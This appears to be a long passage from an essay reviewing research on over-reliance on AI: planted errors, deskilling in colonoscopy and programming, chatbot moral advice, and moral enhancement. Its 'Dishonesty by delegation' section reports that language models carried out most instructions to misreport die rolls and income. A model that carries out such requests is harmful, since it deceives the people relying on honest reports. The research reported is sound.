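The planted errors in these experiments were much more frequent than users of a good system would expect. Half of ChatGPT's recommendations were faulty in the trials in Pakistan, as were 12 of the last 40 suggestions that Dratsch and colleagues gave to radiologists. Disease can also be more common in experiments than in practice. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examines how a high rate of cancer affects radiologists, using mammograms from a group of women, half of whom had the disease. Ordinary screening finds cancer in only a small fraction of women, so a radiologist at work has much less reason to expect it in the next image.

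Researchers plant errors because real ones can be too rare to study easily. If a machine errs once in 1,000 cases, they would have to follow 100,000 cases to see how people respond to 100 errors, and would need an independent way of knowing the right answer in each. But frequent errors inflate the average harm. If doctors lose 28 points on each faulty case and only one case in 50 is faulty, their average score drops by about half a point compared with perfect advice. Frequent errors may also make people more suspicious than they would be after months of correct answers, so people might miss a larger share of errors at work than in a study.

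Real work also differs from an experiment in ways that could make people more careful. Xu and colleagues note that their doctors had only a photograph, without the patient's history or a physical examination. A doctor in a clinic can ask another question or call a colleague, and she knows a mistake could hurt a patient. But she may also be tired, and more rushed than a volunteer.

There is less evidence from practice, and it is harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes whether the chatbot had assisted with the consultation. They did hardly better than chance, which suggests that doctors did not simply copy what it produced. But the doctors may have either checked its output carefully or paid it little attention, and the notes don't show how many of its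 mistakes they caught.

During the Iraq War in 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three crew members. Investigators found that the operators had followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, although they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to look for over-reliance in 1,339 AI incidents reported from 2015 to 2025, and found that it made up a sustained share. But such records leave out most errors that people caught in time and all errors that nobody noticed, so they can't show how often people catch errors.

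A hospital could occasionally add a scan with a known answer and a wrong AI marking to the day's work, with a safeguard to keep the result out of any patient's file. Over a year, it would learn how often its radiologists catch the AI's errors when those errors appear about as often as they normally do. It would probably have to tell the radiologists about the tests, though, and they might then look more carefully than usual.

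## Do skill and critical thinking fade with use?

A radiologist who follows a wrong AI marking may still read scans as well as ever without the AI, so whether relying on machines also weakens people's own skills is a separate question. The moral deskilling argument assumes that skills fade when people practise them less, and researchers have tested this mainly on technical skills.

Poor work by people who rely on software doesn't show whether they have lost a skill, never had it or aren't using it. For example, three accountants may all hand in wrong accounts because their software miscalculated how much value a company's machines lose each year. One may have forgotten how to do the calculation by hand. Another, a trainee who has always had the software, may never have learned it. The third may know how to do it but no longer bother to check the software's figures. Researchers can show that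 someone has lost a skill only if they know how well she did before. To show that she has the skill but isn't using it, they have to give her a good reason to try and see whether she does better. The first accountant probably needs a refresher, the trainee a proper course, and the third more time or a stronger reason to check.

### Losing a skill

A 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team, described in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, examined accountants who had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than a decade. When they no longer had the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. In a 2026 survey in the United States, 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

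The best-known evidence from medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI program that marks suspicious growths on the screen, which they used on some days but not others. In the three months before the program was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without AI, or 22.4 per cent. At their earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of these patients. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, though the true fall could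 plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5.

The study is observational, so AI may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, but researchers can adjust only for what was recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 per cent of the patients. The rate also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as one would expect if their earlier rates had been high by chance. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's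 *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

The examinations done with AI give a further reason for doubt. In randomised trials, AI programs of this kind have raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average. Yet the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of their examinations with AI. That was less than they had found without it a few months earlier, but the difference could be due to chance. A change in the patients would explain both falls more simply, though perhaps the doctors searched so much less carefully that the program could not make up for it.

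Budzyń and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same figures. If doctors who use AI on some days do worse on the others, trials comparing the two kinds of day will exaggerate its benefit. In Poland, AI seems to add 3 points when one compares examinations done with it to those done without it in the same months, but nothing when one compares them to examinations from the autumn before.

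Even if AI caused the whole fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They averaged 27.6 years of experience and still did almost half of their examinations without AI, so they were hardly out of practice after three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, they still have the skill but are not fully using it.

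In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may also redirect their attention. When a program reliably marks growths, doctors might spend less time scanning each image and more time checking that they have seen the whole bowel lining or judging which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues call this skill reallocation and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong.

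In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, the Polish researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating". They also drew a comparison with aviation, citing a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. But a pilot who has left most of the flying to the autopilot for years is more like the accountants than the Polish doctors.

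### Longer studies of colonoscopy

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. Longer studies have not found a similar fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. The difference between before and after was not significant in either group.

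This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. For the less experienced doctors, the last phase came on average 17 months after the first. They would probably have improved in that time anyway, so AI could have held them back without making their detection rate fall. Three of the seven also did no more than 25 examinations each in the last phase.

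The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether by the last phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would fit the idea that the Polish doctors had stopped using their full skill rather than lost it, since people can start paying attention again faster than they can relearn a skill.

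Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after the program was introduced. Those who already found many adenomas improved faster. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But as Pedersen and colleagues point out, doctors may get better over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

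### Never acquiring it

In a 2025 experiment, Bastani and colleagues tested whether AI prevents people from learning by randomly choosing which high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and then giving everyone an exam without it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that students with unrestricted access did better during practice than students without AI, but did worse in the exam and did not notice that they had fallen behind.

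Other students in the experiment used a version of the program designed to protect learning, which gave hints instead of full solutions. Maier and colleagues write that this prevented the loss, while Liu, Christian and colleagues write in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) that it partly reduced it. On either account, the harm came at least partly from how the program helped, not simply from having AI in the classroom.

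Adults learning at work can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised study at the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a programming library none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant, which was able to write all the code. In a quiz straight afterwards, the programmers who had used AI scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent, Scientific American reports. The AI did not save a significant amount of time either, because some programmers spent many minutes working out what to ask it.

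The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned to find them. Programmers need this skill to catch an AI's mistakes, so learning with AI may leave them less able to check its work.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how the programmers used the assistant. Four who simply had it write the code averaged 39 per cent. Seven who asked it only about concepts, and fixed their own errors, averaged 65 per cent, almost as high as the group without AI. They were also nearly as fast as those who delegated everything. These groups are tiny, though, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the seven may already have been keener to learn.

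Some studies have found no harm. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), when beginners worked without AI, those who had trained with an AI code generator did about as well as those who had trained without one, including on a test one week later. The AI group also changed code by hand during training, which may have given them enough practice. Maier and colleagues cite an analysis of many coding studies in which AI made people more productive while they used it but had no significant effect on their learning. An average near zero could hide harm to people who copy answers and benefits for people who ask for explanations.

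### Having a skill but not using it

Liu and colleagues found that adults did worse at fractions after 10 to 15 minutes with an AI assistant. In their first experiment, some participants solved 12 problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, and others solved them alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Those who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while the others solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

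But this comparison was not quite fair. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI, presumably because weak participants with AI could copy enough answers to stay in. In their second experiment, which had 585 participants after exclusions, they tested everyone on easy fractions before anybody got AI. The gap shrank to 6 points, with the AI group solving 71 per cent of problems and the other group 77 per cent. The AI group still skipped slightly more problems, 10 per cent against 7, but this difference could be due to chance.

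AI probably did lower people's unaided scores, though by less than the first experiment suggested. It is less clear that AI made them give up, although Liu and colleagues report the same general pattern in a third experiment on reading comprehension. Some of the gap may reflect practice, since the people without AI had just done 11 problems by hand. Participants' pay also did not depend on their answers, so people who had just watched a machine solve fractions instantly may have seen little point in doing the next one themselves, whereas a nurse working out a dose has a much better reason to try.

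In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65 per cent of the problems alone, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints and 89 per cent for those who said they had not used the AI. This last group had worked alone, like the comparison group, but scored 12 points higher. The groups must therefore have differed in ability or effort, although the easy test at the start had not shown it. Such differences may also explain part of the low score of those who copied answers, so the scores are weaker evidence against copying than they appear.

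### Critical thinking

Critical thinking is harder to test than arithmetic, and some of the most widely discussed research relies on self-reports. In a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, described by Shen and Tamkin, people who work with information reported less mental effort when they used generative AI. This is unsurprising, since people often use such tools to save effort. The reduced effort matters if a lawyer stops thinking about a contract, but probably not if she stops thinking about how to word a lunch invitation. The survey cannot show whether the same people would think less well without AI.

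Self-reports may also miss a real decline. The students in Bastani and colleagues' experiment did not notice theirs, though the programmers who used AI in Anthropic's study did report learning less than those who didn't. Another 2025 survey, by Gerlich, found that people who often use AI tend to think less critically. But people who dislike thinking hard may turn to AI more often, in which case AI would not be the cause.

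A 2025 MIT Media Lab study by Kosmyna and colleagues used scalp electrodes to record people's brain activity while they wrote essays. Liu and colleagues list it among studies limited by small samples. A larger sample would still leave a problem of interpretation. Recordings made during a task may show how hard someone is working at that moment, but a person who works less while a program drafts her essay has not necessarily become less able to write one.

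### Which studies could show lasting harm

Liu and colleagues, and Shen and Tamkin, randomly assigned who got AI, so they can attribute the lower scores to it. But both tested people within about an hour, and the difference might disappear by the next day or grow over years of use. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that experiments can measure whether people learn, but not on the scale at which they now use AI, while companies' usage records cover that scale but do not show what anybody has learned. The paper does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

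*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, unless they belonged to teams for elite programming competitions. Among newer users who reached a leading student competition, those who had shifted more towards AI even tended to do better when AI was forbidden. The paper suggests that these competitions select people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. But the study is observational, and some users may have turned to AI because they had stopped improving.

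Studies like the Polish one would be far more informative with a comparison group. Suppose another centre had never introduced AI, and its detection rate had fallen from 28 to 24 per cent over the same months. AI would then account for only about 2 of the 6 percentage points lost at the centres that had it.

Small losses are also hard to detect. By the usual standard of statistical significance, a study would need about 3,400 examinations in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28 to 25 per cent. That is about five times as many as the Polish doctors did without AI in the later period, and about three times as many as the experienced Norwegian doctors did in each phase. Yet a fall of 3 points would leave 30 more patients in every thousand with an undetected adenoma.

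Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in an order decided by chance. If doctors who used AI first then did worse without it than doctors who had not yet used it, the harm would have persisted after the AI was removed. Researchers could then let them practise unaided for a few weeks and test them again. A quick recovery would suggest that the doctors had been rusty or inattentive, while a lasting gap would be much stronger evidence that they had lost a skill.

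Such a trial would also have to keep the group without AI from using it. In an early pilot for Anthropic's study, 35 per cent of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after clearer instructions. If many people in that group use AI, the two groups become more alike and the study underestimates the effect.

### Practice without the machine

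The most obvious remedy is regular practice without the machine, which Bainbridge already recommended for plant operators. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods with the AI switched off, in routine work or simulation, and to measure doctors' performance both with and without AI. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter about the Polish study, recommend sessions without AI for trainees. Neither letter reports any tests of these proposals.

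The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that practice is enough to maintain skill. The doctors did 648 examinations without AI in three months, more practice than most hospitals would schedule, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, working without it on some days did not protect their skill. They might have searched more carefully if someone had been measuring their unaided work, which is a reason to measure that work separately.

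If AI raises detection by 8 percentage points, a doctor who does 50 examinations a year without it to stay in practice will miss adenomas in about four more patients than they would with it. But several studies of everyday practice have found no such benefit for experienced doctors, and if they are right, those doctors' patients would lose nothing. Trainees could practise on recordings without putting patients at risk.

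Learners could also attempt a task alone before asking AI for help. They would then run into errors and fix them, which seems to have helped the programmers who worked without AI. Xu and colleagues found that it made no difference to accuracy whether people answered before or after seeing a program's suggestion. This does not count against attempting the task first, because their experiment tested the answers people gave at the time rather than what they learned.

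A stricter approach is to withhold complete answers, as the protective tutor did. Maier and colleagues warn that this can discourage weaker students and that people may switch to a program that gives them the answer, so they tested ways of influencing what learners ask for. They had 704 people practise fractions, most with an assistant that offered guidance and gave a complete answer only on request. Between problems, some saw feedback on how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had used no AI or only general guidance, but 1 point if they had asked for the full solution.

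The points made no detectable difference. The feedback roughly halved the odds that people would ask for a complete answer. If people without feedback had asked for one on 40 per cent of the problems, for example, people with feedback would have asked on about 24 per cent. People who got feedback also had about one and a half times the odds of success in the test without AI. This is promising for a simple change that leaves people free to use AI as they like. But the participants took the test right after practising, and the experiment concerned learning a skill rather than keeping one. A few months earlier Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, had told Scientific American that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

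People at work also have less freedom than volunteers to act on such feedback. Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to finish as fast as they could, as many employers would. A junior programmer who learns that she asks for too many complete answers can ask for fewer only if her manager will accept the code a little later.

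## Does machine advice change moral judgement?

Some philosophers hope that machines could help people with moral decisions without making the decisions for them, much as a mathematics tutor can give students hints instead of answers. In *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, Savulescu and Maslen (2015) proposed a program that would monitor its user's circumstances, prompt her to think and advise her what to do. It might warn her that she is short of sleep and may judge badly, or ask whether she would feel remorse after acting. Its advice would start from her own values, because people do not agree on what makes an action right.

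*Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement* (Klincewicz, 2016) describes how a program would arrive at moral advice. The user assigns a weight between 0 and 1 to each value on a list, such as legality, fairness or not harming others. The program estimates how far each possible action would uphold or compromise each value, on a scale from 1 to −1, and multiplies each estimate by that value's weight.

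Suppose a man learns that his neighbour works for cash and hides it from the tax office. He has given not harming others a weight of 1 and legality a weight of 0.5. The program rates reporting her at 1 for legality and −0.6 for not harming others, and keeping quiet at −0.4 for legality and 0.2 for not harming others. If it multiplies each rating by its weight and adds the results, reporting her scores −0.1 and keeping quiet scores 0, so it advises him to keep quiet. If he had set legality at 0.6, it would have advised him to report her. Few people could say whether their own weight for legality is 0.5 or 0.6. The man also didn't choose the −0.6 rating for reporting her, which is a moral judgement too.

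Savulescu later developed the idea with Alberto Giubilini in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Their adviser resembles the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the non-moral facts, has no favourites and is always consistent. But the adviser would tell the user only what she ought to do if she holds certain principles. It would mainly help people who fall short of their own standards, such as a shopper who cares about animals but has no time to find out which eggs come from well-treated hens. The user would still decide, and unwelcome advice might make her reconsider her principles. For example, someone who says she wants to be more altruistic might think again when the adviser suggests giving away most of her spare income.

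The shopper needs only facts, which she can accept without giving up any moral judgement, but the man with the neighbour gets a verdict. In *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022) warn that such tools could lead people to adopt beliefs and make decisions without adequate reasons. They also describe uses that leave more of the thinking to users, such as training them in advance to notice other people's feelings or giving them arguments on both sides.

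### Objections from psychology

Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, argue that the adviser doesn't fit human psychology because people have no stable set of values to enter into the program. Their co-author Shannon Vallor developed the idea of moral deskilling. In their view, what people care about varies with the situation, how others describe it and what they have recently experienced, so they can never state "true" values free of these influences. The man might set legality at 0.6 after reading about tax fraud and at 0.5 after meeting his neighbour's children. Liu and colleagues think people need this flexibility to cope with situations they didn't foresee.

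Their argument is strongest where values conflict. It is weaker for simple lapses, since a shopper who means to buy free-range eggs but forgets isn't being flexible, and a reminder would do her no harm.

Liu and colleagues also point out that deciding whether to accept moral advice is itself a moral judgement, open to the same biases the adviser is supposed to correct. They expect people to accept the advice that suits them and reject the rest. A program that learned from these reactions would end up telling people what they want to hear. People who followed its advice without thinking would risk moral deskilling. Liu and colleagues are more hopeful about a narrower adviser for doctors, whose profession already has shared ethical principles and trained ethicists, though they expect some of the same problems there.

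Klincewicz has the opposite complaint, that a program tied to its user's values cannot correct bad ones. He imagines a man who sees a police officer abusing a Chinese person and doesn't report it because he is prejudiced against Chinese people. Even if the man gave fairness the highest weight and the program told him to report the officer, he would find a reason why fairness didn't apply. Klincewicz would prefer a program that uses moral theories to argue with its user. He expects it to persuade some people who wouldn't accept the same arguments from a person, partly because people trust automated systems more than they should. In effect he wants to use over-reliance for a good purpose, and how safe that is depends on how good the program's arguments are.

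### What would count as harm

Suppose a member of a hospital committee ranks a homeless patient fifth after seeing a program's advice, but would have ranked him second without it. The advice has changed her answer, but whether it has made it worse depends on where the patient should be on the list. Even a worse answer wouldn't show that she has become a poorer judge, since she might still rank the next patient well on her own.

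To show that machine advice changes people's moral judgements, researchers can compare people who received different advice, or none. To show that it makes those judgements worse, they also need an independent standard of what is right. To show that it weakens the capacity to judge, they have to test people without the advice, both before and after a period of using it, as with technical skills.

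### Conformity to a machine

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people would often agree with a group that gave plainly wrong answers. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), Venerina, Koch and colleagues adapted his experiment to moral dilemmas and machines. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 dilemmas, most of them about letting one person die to save five. Participants rated the action in each dilemma from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (absolutely necessary).

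The researchers divided the participants at random into four groups. A control group answered without any influence. A second group answered in a video call with six actors posing as participants, who all gave the same scripted answer, and the real participant always spoke third from last. A third group heard the answer of what they believed was an AI, though a person was playing recordings in a synthetic voice. The last group heard an AI that also gave one or two sentences of reasons, such as that an option would save more lives. In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the scripted answer contradicted the one people normally give.

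Venerina and colleagues measured the average distance between participants' ratings and a set of reference answers, and took a smaller distance to mean more conformity. The distance was 1.56 points for people who heard the AI without reasons, 1.23 for those who heard it with reasons and 1.12 for those who faced the human majority. The reasons made a clear difference. The gap between the AI with reasons and the human majority could be due to chance, and the researchers conclude that the two had a comparable influence. But with only about 40 people in each group, the true gap could still be as much as 0.4 points in the human majority's favour, about the same as the gap measured between the majority and the AI without reasons.

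The reference answers present a more serious problem. Venerina and colleagues write that these came from the control group, which had no advice. If so, a smaller distance would mean that participants answered more like people nobody had influenced, which is the opposite of conformity. Their conclusion holds only if they instead measured the distance from the scripted answers. They are also inconsistent about the direction of the change. They describe the scripted answers as deontological, meaning guided by rules such as not killing, but conclude that the AI's reasons made people more inclined to sacrifice one person for several.

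The paper does not report how often participants changed their answers. They did not answer the dilemmas before hearing the advice, so the experiment can compare groups but cannot show which individuals changed their minds.

Participants also wrote down each answer after saying it aloud. In the group with the human majority, 56 per cent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, so people often seem to have agreed with the others only for show. The figure was 2.6 per cent in the group whose AI gave reasons and 0.8 per cent in the group whose AI gave none. Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI's reasons changed people's real opinions, perhaps lastingly. But spoken and written answers would also match if people had ignored the AI, and the lowest figure came from the group that the researchers themselves think the AI influenced least. Participants also wrote each answer only a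 moment after speaking, so the results can't show whether a changed opinion lasts.

Venerina and colleagues also interviewed some participants. People who had faced the human majority spoke of anxiety and fear of judgement. Those who had heard the AI's advice without its reasons mostly dismissed it. One called the AI "a soulless machine", and another asked, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." People who had heard its reasons took it more seriously. One had thought an action categorically wrong until the AI described the situation as ambiguous. Another agreed that the AI knew more about morality than they did, but said of the decision, "I felt that the authorship was mine". The interviews illustrate how people experienced the advice, but the researchers did not analyse them systematically.

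### ChatGPT and the runaway trolley

An older and larger experiment, reported in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), suggests that people are poor judges of how much advice has influenced them. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, the researchers repeatedly asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers sometimes favoured the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. The researchers then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of six such answers, three of which favoured the sacrifice, and attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser.

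Participants received advice before judging one of two dilemmas about a runaway trolley that would kill five people. In one, they could switch the trolley to a track where it would kill one person. In the other, they could push a large stranger off a bridge to stop it. In both, people were more likely to approve of the sacrifice if the advice had favoured it. In the bridge dilemma, the advice reversed the majority view. Whether people thought the advice came from ChatGPT made little difference.

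When asked whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, 80 per cent of participants said yes. But the judgements they thought they would have made alone also depended on the advice they had read. Because the advice was assigned at random, the groups should have given similar answers if participants had been able to discount it. The participant who felt like the author may have been equally mistaken.

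Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 people who correctly remembered both who had advised them and what the advice was. They had probably paid the most attention to the advice, so the effect across all participants may have been smaller. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it shows that the two kinds of advice led to different answers, but not how far each kind moved people from their own view.

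*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 participants, in which ChatGPT's advice influenced people about as much as an expert's. The advice had less effect on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions. People who were more afraid of being wrong were more easily influenced, but trust in AI did not explain why some people were influenced more than others.

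People may also like the way language models write about morality. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) gave 286 Americans ten pairs of short explanations of why an act, such as an armed robbery, was or wasn't wrong. A philosophy student had written one explanation in each pair and GPT-4 had written the other. Participants rated GPT-4's explanations higher on almost every quality, including trustworthiness, before they learned that a computer was involved, so deference to a machine cannot explain the ratings.

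These experiments measure changed answers or people's opinion of moral arguments. They don't show that the answers got worse, because philosophers disagree about when it is right to sacrifice one person for five, and changing one's mind after hearing a good argument is part of moral thinking. Krügel and colleagues' result should worry us because the advice was arbitrary. A person who had opened the same chatbot a minute later might have received and adopted the opposite advice. Researchers could test whether people weigh a machine's reasons or merely follow them by giving some participants a good argument and others an equally fluent bad one. If both persuaded people equally often, Klincewicz's arguing program would be dangerous.

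### Dishonesty by delegation

Honesty is easier to study because a false report is false under any moral theory. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people one cent for each point they reported across ten die rolls. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them.

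| How participants reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| They told the machine what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| They chose one of three sets of examples for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people cheat more when they can get a machine to cheat without telling it exactly what to do. For example, someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to spell out the lie, as they would if they wrote a rule to report every two as a six.

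The 15 per cent figure exaggerates the contrast, though. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time. But Köbis and colleagues also compared the numbers that people or their machines reported, and their main findings held.

The researchers then asked people to write instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked the agent to cheat, with no clear difference between instructions for humans and for machines. In a similar study about declaring income for tax, people intended machines to declare 83 per cent of it and humans 85 per cent. The agents differed far more in how often they obeyed. Humans carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing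 cost them money. Language models carried out about 60 per cent in the tax study and 95 per cent in the die study.

Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced this most, while a general reminder about fairness and integrity had much less effect. Companies have since replaced the models in these studies, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rates may be different now. But delegating to a machine still removes a safeguard when a human employee would have refused. Suppose the head of a benefits agency wants to save money. If she orders an officer to reject valid claims, the officer may object. If she sets a program's target to "reduce spending", she may get the same result without giving that order, and possibly without anyone noticing that she caused it.

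Delegation doesn't always leave people worse off. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports an experiment in which people could secretly let a language model decide for them. They often did, but payoffs were about the same as when participants knew they were dealing with a person.

Köbis and colleagues show that an interface can make people's conduct worse, but this is not evidence of moral deskilling. Participants were randomly assigned to use the dial, and the few minutes they spent using it were too short a time to lose a skill. Most probably knew that they were cheating, or could have worked it out. Designers can therefore provide part of the remedy by requiring people to state what they want the machine to do. After trying both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74 per cent of participants in the later studies said they would rather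 do it themselves in future.

### Testing the capacity itself

None of these experiments tests whether advice weakens moral judgement, because none follows people through months of use and then takes the advice away. Such a test could measure whether people notice what matters in a decision, which is part of moral judgement and easier to agree on than what the right decision is.

For example, researchers could ask 200 social workers to list the important considerations in ten written cases. Each case would include one consideration that experienced colleagues agree is relevant, such as a son who answers every question put to his elderly mother. Half of the social workers would then use an AI adviser for a year, after which everyone would assess ten new cases without it. If the users went from noticing seven of the ten considerations to five, while the others stayed at seven, this would be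 good evidence that the users' unaided judgement had suffered.

### Moral exercises for overseers

One proposed remedy is for people to practise moral judgement together. In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) developed "moral exercises" for people who oversee AI, inspired by how early monastic communities made decisions. They tried the exercises in 2024 with a company, a group of researchers and a group of students.

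Participants read about one use of AI, and each wrote down the risks they saw and chose the one they considered most serious. They did the same with recommendations for reducing the risks. Then they sat in a circle and took turns reading out what they had written, without explaining or defending it, while the others took notes. Finally, each picked somebody else's recommendation that seemed especially relevant. With this format, quiet people get as much time as confident ones and everyone has to consider a risk they may have missed, but the group doesn't learn which answer is right.

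The exercises give people practice at noticing and weighing, the parts of moral judgement that they may use less when a machine advises them. But Crafa and Scantamburlo ran the pilots to explore whether the exercises are feasible, so the results don't show that people who do them catch more of a machine's bad decisions. They consider regular practice necessary for a real effect, as one would expect if moral judgement is a skill. Researchers could test whether the exercises help by giving them to half of the social workers who use the adviser and comparing what the two halves notice at the end of the year.

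Exercises of this kind seem better suited to people who design or buy a system than to those who use it under time pressure. A benefits officer with 36 seconds for each flag has no time to apply the judgement such an exercise trains, but her managers could do the exercise before they decide how fast she must work.

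## DeGrazia on what makes a moral decision valuable

Suppose a program once flagged a woman's benefits claim, and two officers each decide, correctly, to keep paying her. One has read the file and knows that she shares an account with her disabled mother. The other keeps paying because the program has dropped the flag. If the officer who read the file made the better decision, even though the woman gets her money either way, then judging for oneself must matter apart from the result, and defenders of human judgement need to say how much.

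The philosopher David DeGrazia took up a similar question in a 2014 paper on moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs, brain stimulation or genetic selection to make people morally better. His examples include using propranolol, a heart drug, to reduce unconscious racial bias, and electrical brain stimulation to reduce aggression. He thinks such methods deserve an open mind because moral instruction has not ended genocide, slavery or mass poverty, and because technology lets ever smaller groups do terrible harm. The paper is not about automation, and the applications to machines below are not his.

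A drug and a computer program can both make someone behave better without her thinking harder. Critics of either may suspect that the improved behaviour is worth less because it isn't really hers.

### Motivation, insight and behaviour

DeGrazia distinguishes three kinds of moral improvement. Motivational improvement means that a person has better motives, better character traits or a stronger will to do right. Improved insight means that she better understands what is right and can draw on that understanding when she has to decide. Behavioural improvement means that she does the right thing more often.

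Better motivation and better insight both tend to improve behaviour. If an officer wants to treat people fairly and learns that carers often share accounts with relatives, she will stop fewer payments by mistake, although she is no kinder than before. If she already knew this but couldn't be bothered to open the file, stronger motivation would have the same effect. DeGrazia admits that separating motivation from insight may be too simple, since emotions may help people see what is right as well as move them to do it.

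DeGrazia assumes that better behaviour is highly desirable because it gives people and other sentient beings better lives. Motivation and insight are therefore valuable at least as means to better behaviour. He leaves open whether either is also valuable in itself. That question becomes pressing when people rely on machines, because an officer who follows a good program may treat more claimants correctly while caring and understanding no more than she did before.

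### The freedom to fall

The philosopher John Harris objected that virtue requires the freedom to do wrong, which he called the "freedom to fall". DeGrazia quotes him as writing, "Without the freedom to fall, good cannot be a choice". Harris added that he would not want to sacrifice freedom even for survival.

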